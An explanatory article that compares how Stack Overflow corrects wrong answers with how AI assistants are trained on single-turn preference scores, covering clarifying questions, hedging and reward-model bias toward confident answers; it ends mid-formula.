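# How Technical Q&A Communities Correct Wrong Answers, and What Assistant Training Keeps of It

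## How a question-and-answer site and an assistant's training each judge an answer

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's technical questions without pay. Joel Spolsky and Jeff Atwood opened it in 2008. In *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted 14.5 million questions and 22.7 million answers on the site as of August 2017. Programmers now take many of the same questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, language models that companies have trained to reply to requests.

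On a question-and-answer site, many people judge an answer, and they can revise that judgement for years. In the best-known form of assistant training, the model writes an answer, the answer is scored once, and training moves on to another prompt. The difference matters most for wrong answers, because many of them look right at first.

### The life of a question

A question on Stack Overflow has a title, a description of the problem, usually some code, and tags that name the language or tool. In *Stack Overflow Launches*, the Joel on Software essay that announced the site, Spolsky planned for each question to appear once and work like a Wikipedia article on a very narrow subject. He was reacting to older forums, where a search might turn up an outdated answer for Windows 3.1, or a seven-page discussion whose one decent answer had a security hole.

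Spolsky's remedy was voting and editing, with no discussion. The site sorts answers by votes, so a conversation in the answers falls out of order as soon as people vote. An asker who left out a detail should add it to the question, and the answerer should then rewrite the answer to match, so that the next visitor finds one clean question with one clean answer. Spolsky promised that a link to the site would always lead to a good answer, because anyone who found a bug in the answer could fix it.

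A question usually has several competing answers. Readers vote each one up or down, and its score is the upvotes minus the downvotes. The asker can also choose to mark one answer as accepted, meaning that it solved the problem. In the 2008 design, the accepted answer appeared above all the others. Neither votes nor acceptance closes the question, so someone can post a better answer years later.

A comment is a short note beneath a question or an answer. Spolsky's essay doesn't provide for comments, but users wrote 115,764 of them under answers by the end of 2008. Zhang and colleagues call an answer and its comments an "answer thread." The company's guidance treats comments as temporary sticky notes. It recommends using them to ask for clarification, criticize or add relevant information, but discourages using them for corrections, which are supposed to be made by editing the answer.

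A user needs 2,000 points of reputation, the site's measure of standing, to edit somebody else's answer directly. A user with fewer points can suggest an edit, which waits in a queue until reviewers approve or reject it. The answer's author can undo an edit by restoring the earlier text. Zhang and colleagues point out that users can get contradictory instructions about corrections. Reviewers rejected one suggested edit and told its writer to post a comment or a new answer instead, but under the guidance on comments, corrections should be made as edits.

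*What is reputation?*, a help page for the version of its software that Stack Overflow sells to firms, describes reputation as a rough measurement of how much the community trusts a user. A user earns 10 points for each upvote on an answer, 15 for an accepted answer, and 2 for an approved suggested edit. Comments earn no points, even when upvoted.

Users gain privileges as they earn points. An old table on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss how the site and its sister sites work, lists the traditional thresholds: 15 points to vote up, 50 to comment anywhere, 125 to vote down, 2,000 to edit freely, 3,000 to vote to close a question, and 10,000 to see deleted posts. Askers and answerers could always comment within their own threads. Under these thresholds, newcomers could vote answers up long before they could vote them down.

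The company has since relaxed the requirements for new users to take part. In October 2025 it opened commenting to every registered user, grouped replies under the comment they respond to, and let everyone vote on comments (Stack Overflow, *A new look for comments*, 2025). A month later it announced "free votes" for people who have not yet earned the ordinary right to vote (Stack Overflow, 2025). *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (Stack Overflow, 2025) states that the aim was to let new users contribute immediately. In February 2026 the company also extended to all users an experiment with opinion-based questions, which it had historically closed, and presented this as a step away from the "single right answer" (Stack Overflow, 2026). Research on commenting from before October 2025 therefore describes a more select group of commenters than the site has now.

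### A correction that outscored its answer

One thread from Zhang and colleagues' study shows how these parts work. The answer recommended `overflow:hidden`, an instruction in CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The instruction makes a browser cut off any content that extends outside its box. The asker accepted the answer in July 2010. In March 2013, another user commented that the answer was not completely correct and pointed out a limitation of the instruction. When the researchers looked, the answer had a score of 376 and the comment had 1,135.

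The two scores are not quite comparable, because readers can vote an answer down but can only vote a comment up. Even so, the comment scored three times as high as the answer, although it arrived late, sat below the text it corrected, and earned its writer no points. The asker's verdict in 2010 was probably sincere, and the suggestion may well have worked on the asker's page. But acceptance records only that one person was satisfied on one occasion. Other readers, with other pages, established where the advice stopped working.

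The readers added a correction next to the answer but left its text unchanged. The answer kept its acceptance mark and high score, and anyone who copied the code without reading further also copied the flaw. Spolsky's design called for someone to repair the answer itself. The site's strength here was that the written objection stayed on the page, where later readers could find and endorse it.

### How an assistant learns to answer

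Assistant training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of writing. It continues the text it is given, whether or not that answers a question. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with state governors and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, an assistant built on a Llama base model, gave the name and the dates of both terms, then stopped.

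The first step towards that behaviour is imitation. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers word by word. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. This training rewards the model for matching the example, so if the example is wrong or leaves out a condition, the model learns that too.

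Preference pairs come next. A person sees a prompt with two or more answers and picks one or ranks them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how developers then reduce these judgements to pairs, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. This discards how much better the chosen answer was, and the reason for the choice is usually missing too, so a label looks the same whether the rejected answer contained a dangerous command or was just curt.

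The pairs serve to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number, *r*. The training assumes that the probability of a person choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their two numbers. For each pair the developer minimises this loss:

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 higher, the loss falls to about 0.13, and if it scores 2 lower, the loss rises to about 2.13. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

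Adding 100 to every number leaves the loss unchanged, so no value of *r* means "correct". When both answers in a pair are wrong, the judge still picks the less bad one, and the reward model learns to give higher numbers to whatever set it apart. Each number also covers the whole answer, so it can't show that a command was correct but a warning was missing. In the studies that Lambert and colleagues cite, reward models agreed with human judges only about 60 to 75 per cent of the time.

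The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts for this step. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, optimising too hard for its score produces answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from its starting point. The training maximises the average reward minus β times the distance between the new model and the old one, so a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

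### What "single-turn" means, and how far it still applies

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation, and the learner has to act again. In Lambert's example, a thermostat switches the heater on, the room warms up, and the next decision starts from a warmer room. The standard recipe for training assistants removes this feedback. Prompts come from a fixed list, the complete answer counts as one action, and the episode ends after the reward model scores it once. Nothing in the answer affects which prompt comes next. This training is single-turn, with no later reply, correction or outcome.

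Training is single-turn if only the next reply gets a score, even when the prompt contains twenty earlier messages. A common method of imitation training similarly makes each assistant reply in a conversation a separate example, keeping the messages before the reply and dropping everything after it. If a user's second message says that the suggested command deleted the wrong files, the model can learn how to respond to a complaint. But the faulty first reply also becomes an example to imitate, with the complaint cut off, unless somebody filters it out.

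This still describes the preference stage of training quite well in 2026. Lambert gives a single step as the usual case, while noting that developers can model longer exchanges. But that stage is now a smaller part of training. Tülu 3 added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this the core of training for its R1 model, and used preference-based reward models only in a final stage that combined both kinds of reward. A checked mathematics problem is still a single turn, even when the model writes pages of reasoning before it answers, but the score is better founded because it doesn't depend on which answer a reader preferred.

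Coding agents are a bigger departure. An agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, so its own actions shape what it sees next, as with the thermostat. Several developers now use extensive reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for different kinds of task, then merge their skills into one model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each drew on more than ten such specialists, and Kimi K3 on nine. The companies behind the leading closed models have not published full recipes, so outsiders can't tell what share of their training is still single-turn.

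A failing test corrects an agent faster than any forum could, but it covers only what someone thought to test, and it can correct the agent only until the episode ends. The comment on `overflow:hidden` came from a stranger 32 months after the asker had declared the matter closed, and these training recipes include no equivalent of such a late comment.

### Four properties of an honest technical answer

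To compare the two systems it helps to break "a good answer" into parts. An honest technical answer has four properties:

1. It is true as far as the writer can tell.
2. Its confidence fits the evidence.
3. It states the conditions under which it holds.
4. Its writer withdraws or changes it when someone shows it to be wrong.

An answer can be true, honest, complete or suitably confident without being all four. For example, programmers ask whether a dictionary in Python, which stores labelled values, remembers the order in which a program filled it. In 2012 the answer was no, and a programmer who wrote that was being honest. Python has guaranteed the order since version 3.7, released in 2018, so the old answer is now false for most readers, and its author's honesty depends on what he does when a commenter tells him. Somebody who answers "yes" today without naming a version is right but has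 left out a condition. Somebody who ran one short script, saw the right order and wrote "always, guaranteed" happens to be correct on a current version, but one script can't justify that much confidence.

A well-informed judge can check an answer's truth and conditions by reading that answer alone. Confidence is harder to judge, because calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often such claims turn out true, can only be measured over many claims. Willingness to revise can't be judged from a single answer at all, because it takes an objection and a second version. Single-turn training supplies neither, so an assistant can only learn to take back an earlier answer from conversations that happen to include a retraction or from tasks with more than one step.

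The forum keeps much more of this, though in scattered form. Each of its mechanisms involves different people and leaves a different trace.

| Mechanism | Who acts | When | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Any registered user; before October 2025, the asker, the answerer or anyone with 50 points | Any time after the post appears | Signed and dated text under the post, with its own upvotes |
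| Competing answer | Almost any user | Any time, including years later | A separate post with its own score and comments |
| Vote | Users with 15 points (up) or 125 (down); newer users through free votes | Any time | A change in the score, with no name or reason |
| Acceptance | The asker alone | Once an answer satisfies the asker | A mark on one answer |
| Direct edit | The author, or a user with 2,000 points | Any time | A new version, with the old ones in the post's history |
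| Suggested edit | A user with fewer than 2,000 points, then reviewers | Any time; takes effect on approval | The reviewers' decision and, if they approve, a new version |
| Rollback | Usually the answer's author | After an edit | The earlier text again, with the undone edit in the history |
| Reputation | The site's software | After votes, acceptance and approved edits | A points total on the user's profile |

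## Questions asked before answering

On a forum, the question often needs correcting first. An asker leaves out the version number, the error message or the failing code, and a reader who could help asks for it in a comment. The asker can then edit the question to include it, as Spolsky intended.

Some questions have a deeper fault, which programmers call the "XY problem". The asker wants X, believes Y is the way to get it, and asks only about Y. In a standard example, someone asks how to get the last three characters of a file name. A commenter asks why and learns that the asker wants the file's extension. Some extensions, such as ".jpeg", have more than three letters, so a program based on a correct answer to the original question would sometimes fail. To catch this, the commenter had to question the request itself, because asking for more detail about Y wouldn't have helped.

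### What happens under a question

In *An empirical study of question discussions on Stack Overflow*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a December 2021 copy of the site's database to work out when people commented on, edited and answered each question. Of about 22 million questions, 13 million (59.2 per cent) had comments, with a median of three. The share rose from 32.3 per cent for questions asked in 2008 to 59.3 per cent for those asked in 2013, then stayed roughly level.

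Among the 10.5 million questions with both comments and answers, 76.2 per cent had their first comment before their first answer. In one thread, a reader asked for a concrete example 13 minutes after the question appeared. The asker added one, and 15 minutes later somebody posted an answer that used it. In another, a commenter pointed out that a separate issue was confusing the question, and the asker acknowledged this and rewrote the question.

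Askers joined the discussion under 7.8 million questions, or 60 per cent of the questions that had comments. Answerers joined the discussion under 3.6 million questions, and 79.3 per cent of these answerers commented before posting their answer. Many of them seem to talk to the asker as part of writing the answer.

These figures cover all comments, including quick solutions that nobody posted as answers. *Technical Q&A Site Answer Recommendation via Question Boosting* (2022) gives a narrower count, classing 329,768 of 766,490 comments on Python questions, or 43 per cent, as requests for missing information.

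It is harder to tell how much the discussions help. Questions whose discussion moved into a chat room grew by a median of 114 characters. Most other questions kept their original length, though questions with comments were more likely to grow than questions without. One user told Zhu and colleagues that newcomers often don't realise they can edit a question, so they paste large amounts of information into the comments, where later readers may miss it.

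Questions with more comments also waited longer for an answer. The researchers grouped questions by the number of comments they received before the first answer and compared the median wait in each group. The rank correlation was 0.709, where 1 would mean that the median wait rose with every additional comment. This doesn't show that comments delay answers, since hard questions probably attract more discussion, and a question that waits longer has more time to collect comments. According to the abstract of the study's preprint, though, questions with a few comments tended to get answers faster than questions with none.

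### Why scoring one reply discourages asking

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. An assistant that guesses will satisfy half of the people who send it. An assistant that asks which meaning they intend, then answers, could satisfy all of them. But if a rater scores only the first replies for correctness, the guess averages 0.5 and the question gets 0 because it contains no answer. If the rater scored them one exchange later, the scores would be 0.5 and 1, but single-turn training covers only the first reply.

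Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants so often presume one meaning and answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give an example that fits. A user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply first asked what the user needed. A language model rated the code as more helpful, but a score based on simulated later turns was much higher for the question.

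That is a single case, but the assistants of the time did behave as the conjecture predicts. Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on questions about short passages, and it asked for clarification on only 15 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

### Learning from the questions people asked

Forums hold a large record of clarifying questions and what came of them. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used it to train a system that ranks possible questions about a post. They borrowed an idea from decision theory, the expected value of perfect information: a question is worth asking if the likely replies would be useful. They calculate the value of a question *q* about a post *p* as:

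value(q) = Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a)

The sum runs over the possible replies *a*. P is the probability that the asker gives that reply, and U is the usefulness of the post with the reply added.

One of their examples is a post from somebody who needs help with settings on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. A reader could ask which version of Ubuntu the person has, or whether the machine runs one exact release with one exact kernel, the core of the operating system. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

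| Question | Reply | Probability | Usefulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Names the version | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
| Which version? | "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| This exact release and kernel? | "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| This exact release and kernel? | "No" | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.190 |

The first question scores 0.74 and the second 0.235. A "yes" to the second would be the most useful reply, but it is very unlikely. The formula only ranks questions. Deciding whether to ask anything would also require subtracting the usefulness of the post as it stands and the burden of asking.

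Rao and Daumé took their training data from three of Stack Overflow's sister sites, which cover Ubuntu, Unix and general computer use. Each of the 77,097 examples consisted of the original post, the first comment that asked a question, and the asker's response, which was either an edit to the post or a reply in the comments. The system drew its candidate questions from the ten most similar posts. One part estimated how likely each reply was. Another learned to give a high usefulness score to the actual reply and a low score to replies taken from other posts. The score therefore measured how close a reply was to what had happened on the forum, and didn't take into account whether the post later received a good answer.

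Ten experts then judged 500 posts, with two experts per post, and picked the best of the ten candidate questions. The system's first choice matched at least one expert's pick for 27.7 per cent of posts. The closest competing network matched one for 25.2 per cent, and random choice for 17.5 per cent. The candidates included the question a reader had originally asked. When that question was removed, the differences between the neural networks were no longer statistically significant. The experts rarely agreed on a single best question, though they agreed much more about which ones were acceptable. The forum data clearly helped, but the evidence that the formula helped is weak.

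### Training on simulated replies

Later researchers had language models play the user, so that training could include replies to clarifying questions nobody had asked before. Zhang, Knox and Choi used factual questions for which several people had supplied different correct answers, and simulated one user for each answer. The assistant proposed several clarifying questions, each simulated user replied to them, and the assistant then answered the original question. They trained the assistant to prefer the clarifying question that led to the expected answer for the most users. In a version that could also answer directly, they chose the direct answer when there was a tie, to discourage needless questions.

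The researchers tested three small models on 1,960 questions and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a system gives the expected answers and falls when it gives wrong ones. They compared their method with training on a reward model built from 3.8 million single-turn preferences. Their method scored higher with all three models, reaching 32.8 against 28.3 with Llama 2, 36.5 against 30.9 with Llama 3, and 33.9 against 29.5 with Gemma. Because every system always asked a question, the comparison shows that single-turn ratings are a poor guide to *which* question to ask, but it doesn't test how raters choose between a question and a guess.

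Two other results make the gain less impressive. When the Llama 2 system had to decide whether to ask, it asked in 56 per cent of cases and scored only 24.3. Always asking also helped with unambiguous questions, where there should have been little to clarify. Some of the simulated users' replies probably worked as hints, because these users knew the expected answer and the researchers removed only the replies that contained it.

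Wu and colleagues looked further ahead by simulating the next few turns after each possible reply and scoring the whole conversation. The score rewarded task success and good interaction, and penalized length. In simulated conversations about code, their base model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, solved 9.3 per cent of the problems. Instructing it to ask questions raised this to 11.0 per cent, and the best trained version reached 14.0 per cent.

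They also had 201 people each write a document with an assistant's help. Those using the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time than those using the base model. The version that had only been told to ask questions did worse on time, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". This is the best evidence here that asking can save people time, though it comes from writing tasks, not technical help.

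### Making use of the replies

A clarifying question helps only if the assistant can use the reply. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. One school maths problem became "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", followed in later messages by how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. The experiment covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations.

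Models that averaged about 90 per cent with the complete instruction averaged about 65 per cent when it came in pieces. Averaged over models and tasks, the relative drop was 39 per cent. When the models received the same pieces in a single bulleted list, they kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording didn't cause the drop. Their best attempts got only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep those assumptions after the user had supplied the facts.

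On Stack Overflow, an asker can edit missing details into the question, so the next person to answer gets one complete request. But an assistant in a chat still has the whole conversation in its context, including its own wrong attempts. When Laban and Hayashi ended the conversation with a message restating every detail, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when given the same details as a bulleted list in a fresh conversation.

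All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and research in 2026 suggests that training can remove much of the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user intends. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, reached a similar view and based a training method on it. They first taught a model by example to hold back its answer or ask questions until it had the details. They then gave the same model each problem both as a complete list and as a conversation, and trained its final answers in the conversation to match its answers to the list.

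On the split-up maths problems, Llama 3.1's score rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent, about the same as its 71.5 per cent on complete lists. The score of Phi-4, the largest of the five models, rose from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent on complete lists. The first stage alone raised Llama 3.1's score only to 55.6 per cent, because a model taught only to hold back answers does so too often. Most of the trained models also wrote less, by up to a third, because they no longer produced long solutions to half-described problems. But the models were small, the test had only about 100 problems, and the simulated users always cooperated.

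### When a guess serves better

Clarifying questions cost users time, and a user who has to answer three of them before getting a simple command may reasonably prefer a guess. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put this cost into the reward:

reward = accuracy − α × questions asked − β × words in the answer

On an accuracy scale of 0 to 100, a guess at the earlier request with two equally likely meanings scores 50 on average. Suppose that asking raises accuracy to 100, and that answering for both meanings does too but takes 20 words beyond those every reply needs. If we subtract 10 points for a question and 1 for each extra word, asking scores 90 and covering both meanings scores 80. If we subtract 30 for a question instead, asking scores 70, so covering both is better. If we subtract 60 for a question and 3 for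 each extra word, asking and covering both each score 40, so guessing is best.

Berant and colleagues gave their assistant the two penalties with each request, and it learned to adjust its behaviour to them, including values that weren't used in training. In real use, nobody supplies these numbers. A reply to a clarifying question may take seconds in a chat and hours on a forum. A wrong guess about the colour of a chart is easy to fix, but a wrong guess about which folder to delete may not be. When the user can check the result before acting on it, a good guess that states its assumptions is often better than asking.

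Assistants also have trouble telling when a question is needed. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested this with questions about financial tables, some of which were ambiguous because they left out details such as the year. An untrained model scored 0.177 out of 1 when it always asked first, and 0.312 when it answered straight away. The researchers then trained the model with two extra rewards. The first measured how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed copy of the model gave to the correct answer. This resembles Rao and Daumé's expected value, except that it scores the actual reply. The second rewarded the model for asking about ambiguous questions and penalized it for asking about clear ones or failing to ask about ambiguous ones.

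The trained model scored 0.795. Ordinary imitation training had already reached 0.581 without the model asking anything, so clarification accounts for only part of the improvement. The model asked for clarification on 87.3 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 26.0 per cent of the clear ones. Because only about 16 per cent of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, roughly three in five of its clarifying questions were unnecessary.

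An Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. The reluctance to ask questions that researchers measured in chat assistants in 2024 and 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to current coding agents.

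The XY problem remains largely untested in this work. The simulated users know what they want, and the assistant only has to find out which of several sensible things it is. Chen and colleagues tried a few conversations in which the user stated false values, and Llama 3.1 coped about as well as before, but in those conversations the user noticed the mistake and corrected it. Someone who asks for the last three characters of a file name to get its extension won't notice the mistake. An assistant could give the requested code and add that, if the aim is to get the extension, a different function also handles ".jpeg". The user would have one more sentence to read and wouldn't need to reply.

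## How answers state their limits

An answerer can state what an answer assumes even when nobody asks a clarifying question. Wording that limits a claim in this way is a hedge. Answerers on technical forums use three kinds, and each lets readers do something different.

When someone asks how to replace a word throughout a file, a common answer is `sed -i`, which edits the file in place. One answerer might write "I think `sed -i` does this", which states their confidence. Another might write "`sed -i` does this on Linux, but macOS needs an extra argument after `-i`", which states a condition. A third might label the command "untested", which states how much they have checked it.

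Whether an answer was tested, how certain the answerer is, and which systems it applies to are separate facts, and stating one doesn't tell readers the others. An answerer who ran a command on a Linux laptop can truthfully write "tested", feel certain, and still mislead Mac users if the command behaves differently on their machines.

### What forums ask of answerers

Forums give their clearest guidance on stating the conditions under which an answer holds. The rule in Stack Overflow's *How do I write a good answer?* is "State any limitations, assumptions or simplifications in your answer." The support page for Stack Internal, the company's product for use inside firms, has almost the same rule. That page also counts any answer that gets the asker going in the right direction as helpful. A user with a partial solution should therefore post it and state what it leaves unsolved.

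Norms about testing are looser, and some are older than Stack Overflow. In 2000 a member of the mailing list for Zope, a system for building websites, complained that people were posting misinformation as fact when a moment's checking would have disproved it. Someone replied in *Re: checking what you post*, agreeing about cases where the check takes a moment, but thought that otherwise tagging something as untested was "a reasonable compromise". Contributors to Rosetta Code, a site that collects solutions to the same task in many programming languages, had a similar discussion in *Help talk:Contribute* (2009). One of them had twice seen code posted as "untested", hoped the posters would soon run it, and considered the label acceptable only for a short time.

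*How to answer programming questions online*, PHP Delusions' personal guide to answering on Stack Overflow, includes "Do not answer using guesswork" and "Test your code" among its rules. Its reason is that the asker will forget the question the next day, while other people will keep arriving from search engines for years. By that standard, a writer who says "I think" should often have checked before posting.

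Some hedges mainly protect the writer. In a Meta Stack Exchange discussion about security code, the user IAbstract thought answers containing actual code might need a caveat, and would add a disclaimer to any such code for self-protection. Readers can't tell from a general disclaimer which line might be unsafe, or in what circumstances.

Everything above is rules and opinion. There is little direct evidence on how hedges relate to votes or correctness, and the closest forum data are about questions rather than answers. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of a Stack Exchange site about the Ethereum blockchain. Naming a software version or quoting an error message in a question was associated with an acceptance rate 1.9 to 7.2 percentage points higher.

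The same study shows why such figures should be read with caution. Questions with code had an acceptance rate 8.4 points higher than those without, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points when the researchers compared askers of similar reputation writing about the same topic in the same period. A study of answers would face the same problem, because experienced answerers may say which versions their answers apply to more often and also be right more often. A link between stated conditions and votes therefore wouldn't prove that stating them helped.

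### Why a condition helps more than "might"

In experiments, people react strongly to doubt expressed in AI answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 25 people trivia questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply. The openings were confident ("I'm certain it's"), doubtful ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") or plain ("The answer is"). People then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on both the confident and the plain replies about 90 per cent of the time, and looked the answer up about 90 per cent of the time when the reply was doubtful. A writer who leaves out a hedge may therefore convey certainty without meaning to.

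If forum readers react similarly, nearly all of them will go and check after reading "`sed -i` might work", including the Linux users for whom it works. With "macOS needs an extra argument", Linux users can go ahead and Mac users know what to look for. Neither group has to judge how reliable the writer's confidence is. This matters more on a public page than in a private reply, because later readers will have systems the writer never saw.

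A stated condition also gives other users a specific claim to correct. A Mac user can test the claim about macOS and report if it's wrong, but nobody can refute "might work", because it fits either result. When an answer is labeled "untested", other users at least know what is missing, and one of them can run the code and post the result in a comment.

Public correction also gives people a reason not to overstate. A forum user who posts a guess as fact risks downvotes and a comment explaining the mistake directly under the answer, while skipping the question carries no such risk. The penalty is uneven, as the `overflow:hidden` answer kept its high score despite the correction beneath it. But if its author had stated the limitation, the commenter would have had much less to add. It is an open question how much the risk of downvotes teaches people to hedge.

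Overconfidence also leads readers to make worse decisions, an effect Zhou and colleagues measured in a longer game. Participants went through 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on the AI. When its wording matched its accuracy, they made the right choice 97 per cent of the time. A second group met five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions. They chose correctly in 76 per cent of the affected rounds, and in only 86 per cent of the rounds where the wording was accurate. A third group met five correct answers with needless doubt attached, and scored 66 per cent in the affected rounds but 98 per cent later. People seemed to recover from needless doubt much better than from false confidence, though each group had only 25 people and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

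### Fluent answers with fewer hedges

The best-known comparison of forum answers with an assistant's answers is now mostly of historical interest. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They balanced the sample by popularity, question type, and whether the question was posted before or after ChatGPT's release. They labelled each sentence of the answers after checking it against the accepted answers, official documentation and other sources.

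Fifty-two per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one error, and 77 per cent contained unnecessary material. The error rate was 47 per cent for questions from before ChatGPT's release and 58 per cent for later ones. Many errors came from misunderstanding the question. For example, when someone asked why the file upload area on a web page wasn't working, ChatGPT discussed file paths, but the fault was in the page's code. The study doesn't provide a comparable error rate for people because it used the accepted answers as its main reference.

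Kabir and colleagues also compared the vocabulary of 2,000 other pairs of answers. ChatGPT used about 10 per cent fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than the human answerers did. It also used about 4 per cent fewer words of certainty, such as "always", but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Its answers therefore stated less doubt, and Zhou and colleagues' participants treated plain statements as certain. Human answerers also warned of side effects more often. Counting tentative words can't show whether a "perhaps" was justified, however, and it misses most conditions, such as "on version 3 and later".

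Twelve programmers, most of them students, then compared pairs of answers to the same question, one from Stack Overflow and one from ChatGPT, in identical formatting. They had 20 minutes and could search the web and run code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.8 per cent of the time, and 77.3 per cent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39.3 per cent of the time. When asked why they had missed errors, seven mentioned explanations that seemed logical and answers that were thorough and easy to read.

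The 77.3 per cent figure is high partly because ChatGPT's answers were wrong for five of the eight questions chosen. Participants preferred the human answer in about two thirds of comparisons and rated human answers higher for correctness, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21. So good presentation didn't usually lead participants to prefer a worse answer, but it did help to hide errors.

These error rates are weak evidence about assistants in 2026. Even at the time, GPT-4 correctly answered 6 of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. The finding about readers may remain true for longer, because mistakes don't necessarily become easier to notice as they become rarer.

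In a later comparison that used different measures, *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025) put 768 questions to GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They scored how closely each reply resembled the accepted answer, with a maximum of 1. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.64 and Llama 2 averaged 0.62.

Resemblance was a poor guide to correctness. Llama 2 scored 0.89 on a Java question with code that returned the wrong data. On another question, GPT-3.5 correctly replied that the requested kind of PDF export was impossible, but scored 0.10 because it also suggested alternatives. The researchers also had the models judge whether the answers matched in meaning. GPT-3.5 rated 22.1 per cent of the matches as low and Llama 2 rated 7.4 per cent as low. A researcher who checked a sample by hand put the figure at about 44 per cent. The study's results therefore can't be used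 to update Kabir and colleagues' error rate.

Da Silva and colleagues compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with the accepted answers. Questions about frameworks and libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build on, made up 39.6 per cent of GPT-3.5's low-similarity group and 34.9 per cent of Llama 2's. They suggest that such questions may also depend on versions and on how the user's machine is set up. A careful answerer would state these conditions.

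### How scoring can train hedges away

During training, an assistant gets a score instead of comments. Zhou and colleagues examined the preference pairs behind one open reward model to see what raises that score. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47 per cent of the chosen answers and 5.02 per cent of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72 per cent of the chosen answers and 2.95 per cent of the rejected ones. So the raters marked down doubt but didn't favour confident wording. In direct comparisons, they chose doubtful answers about 9 per cent less often than plain ones.

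That bias is small and may not be a mistake. An answer that begins "I'm not sure" may be worse in other ways, and the comparison didn't account for correctness.

The reward model's preference was much stronger. Given openings like those in the reader experiment, it scored plain ones at 4.03 on average, confident ones at 0.82 and doubtful ones at −1.86. Under the usual assumption that only the difference between two scores matters, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings predicts that a person would choose the plain one 99.7 per cent of the time. Openings without an answer are unusual input, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the order of the scores is consistent with how GPT-3 behaved. Its base and imitation-trained versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often.

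Reward models have a similar bias toward high stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score to copies of the same answer, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. They picked the scores at random, so the scores carried no information about the answer. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when human raters had rejected the answer.

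Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One was to train the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Compared with standard training, this reduced one Llama 3 model's calibration error on school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. The other repair left the reward model alone and corrected its score afterwards:

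adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

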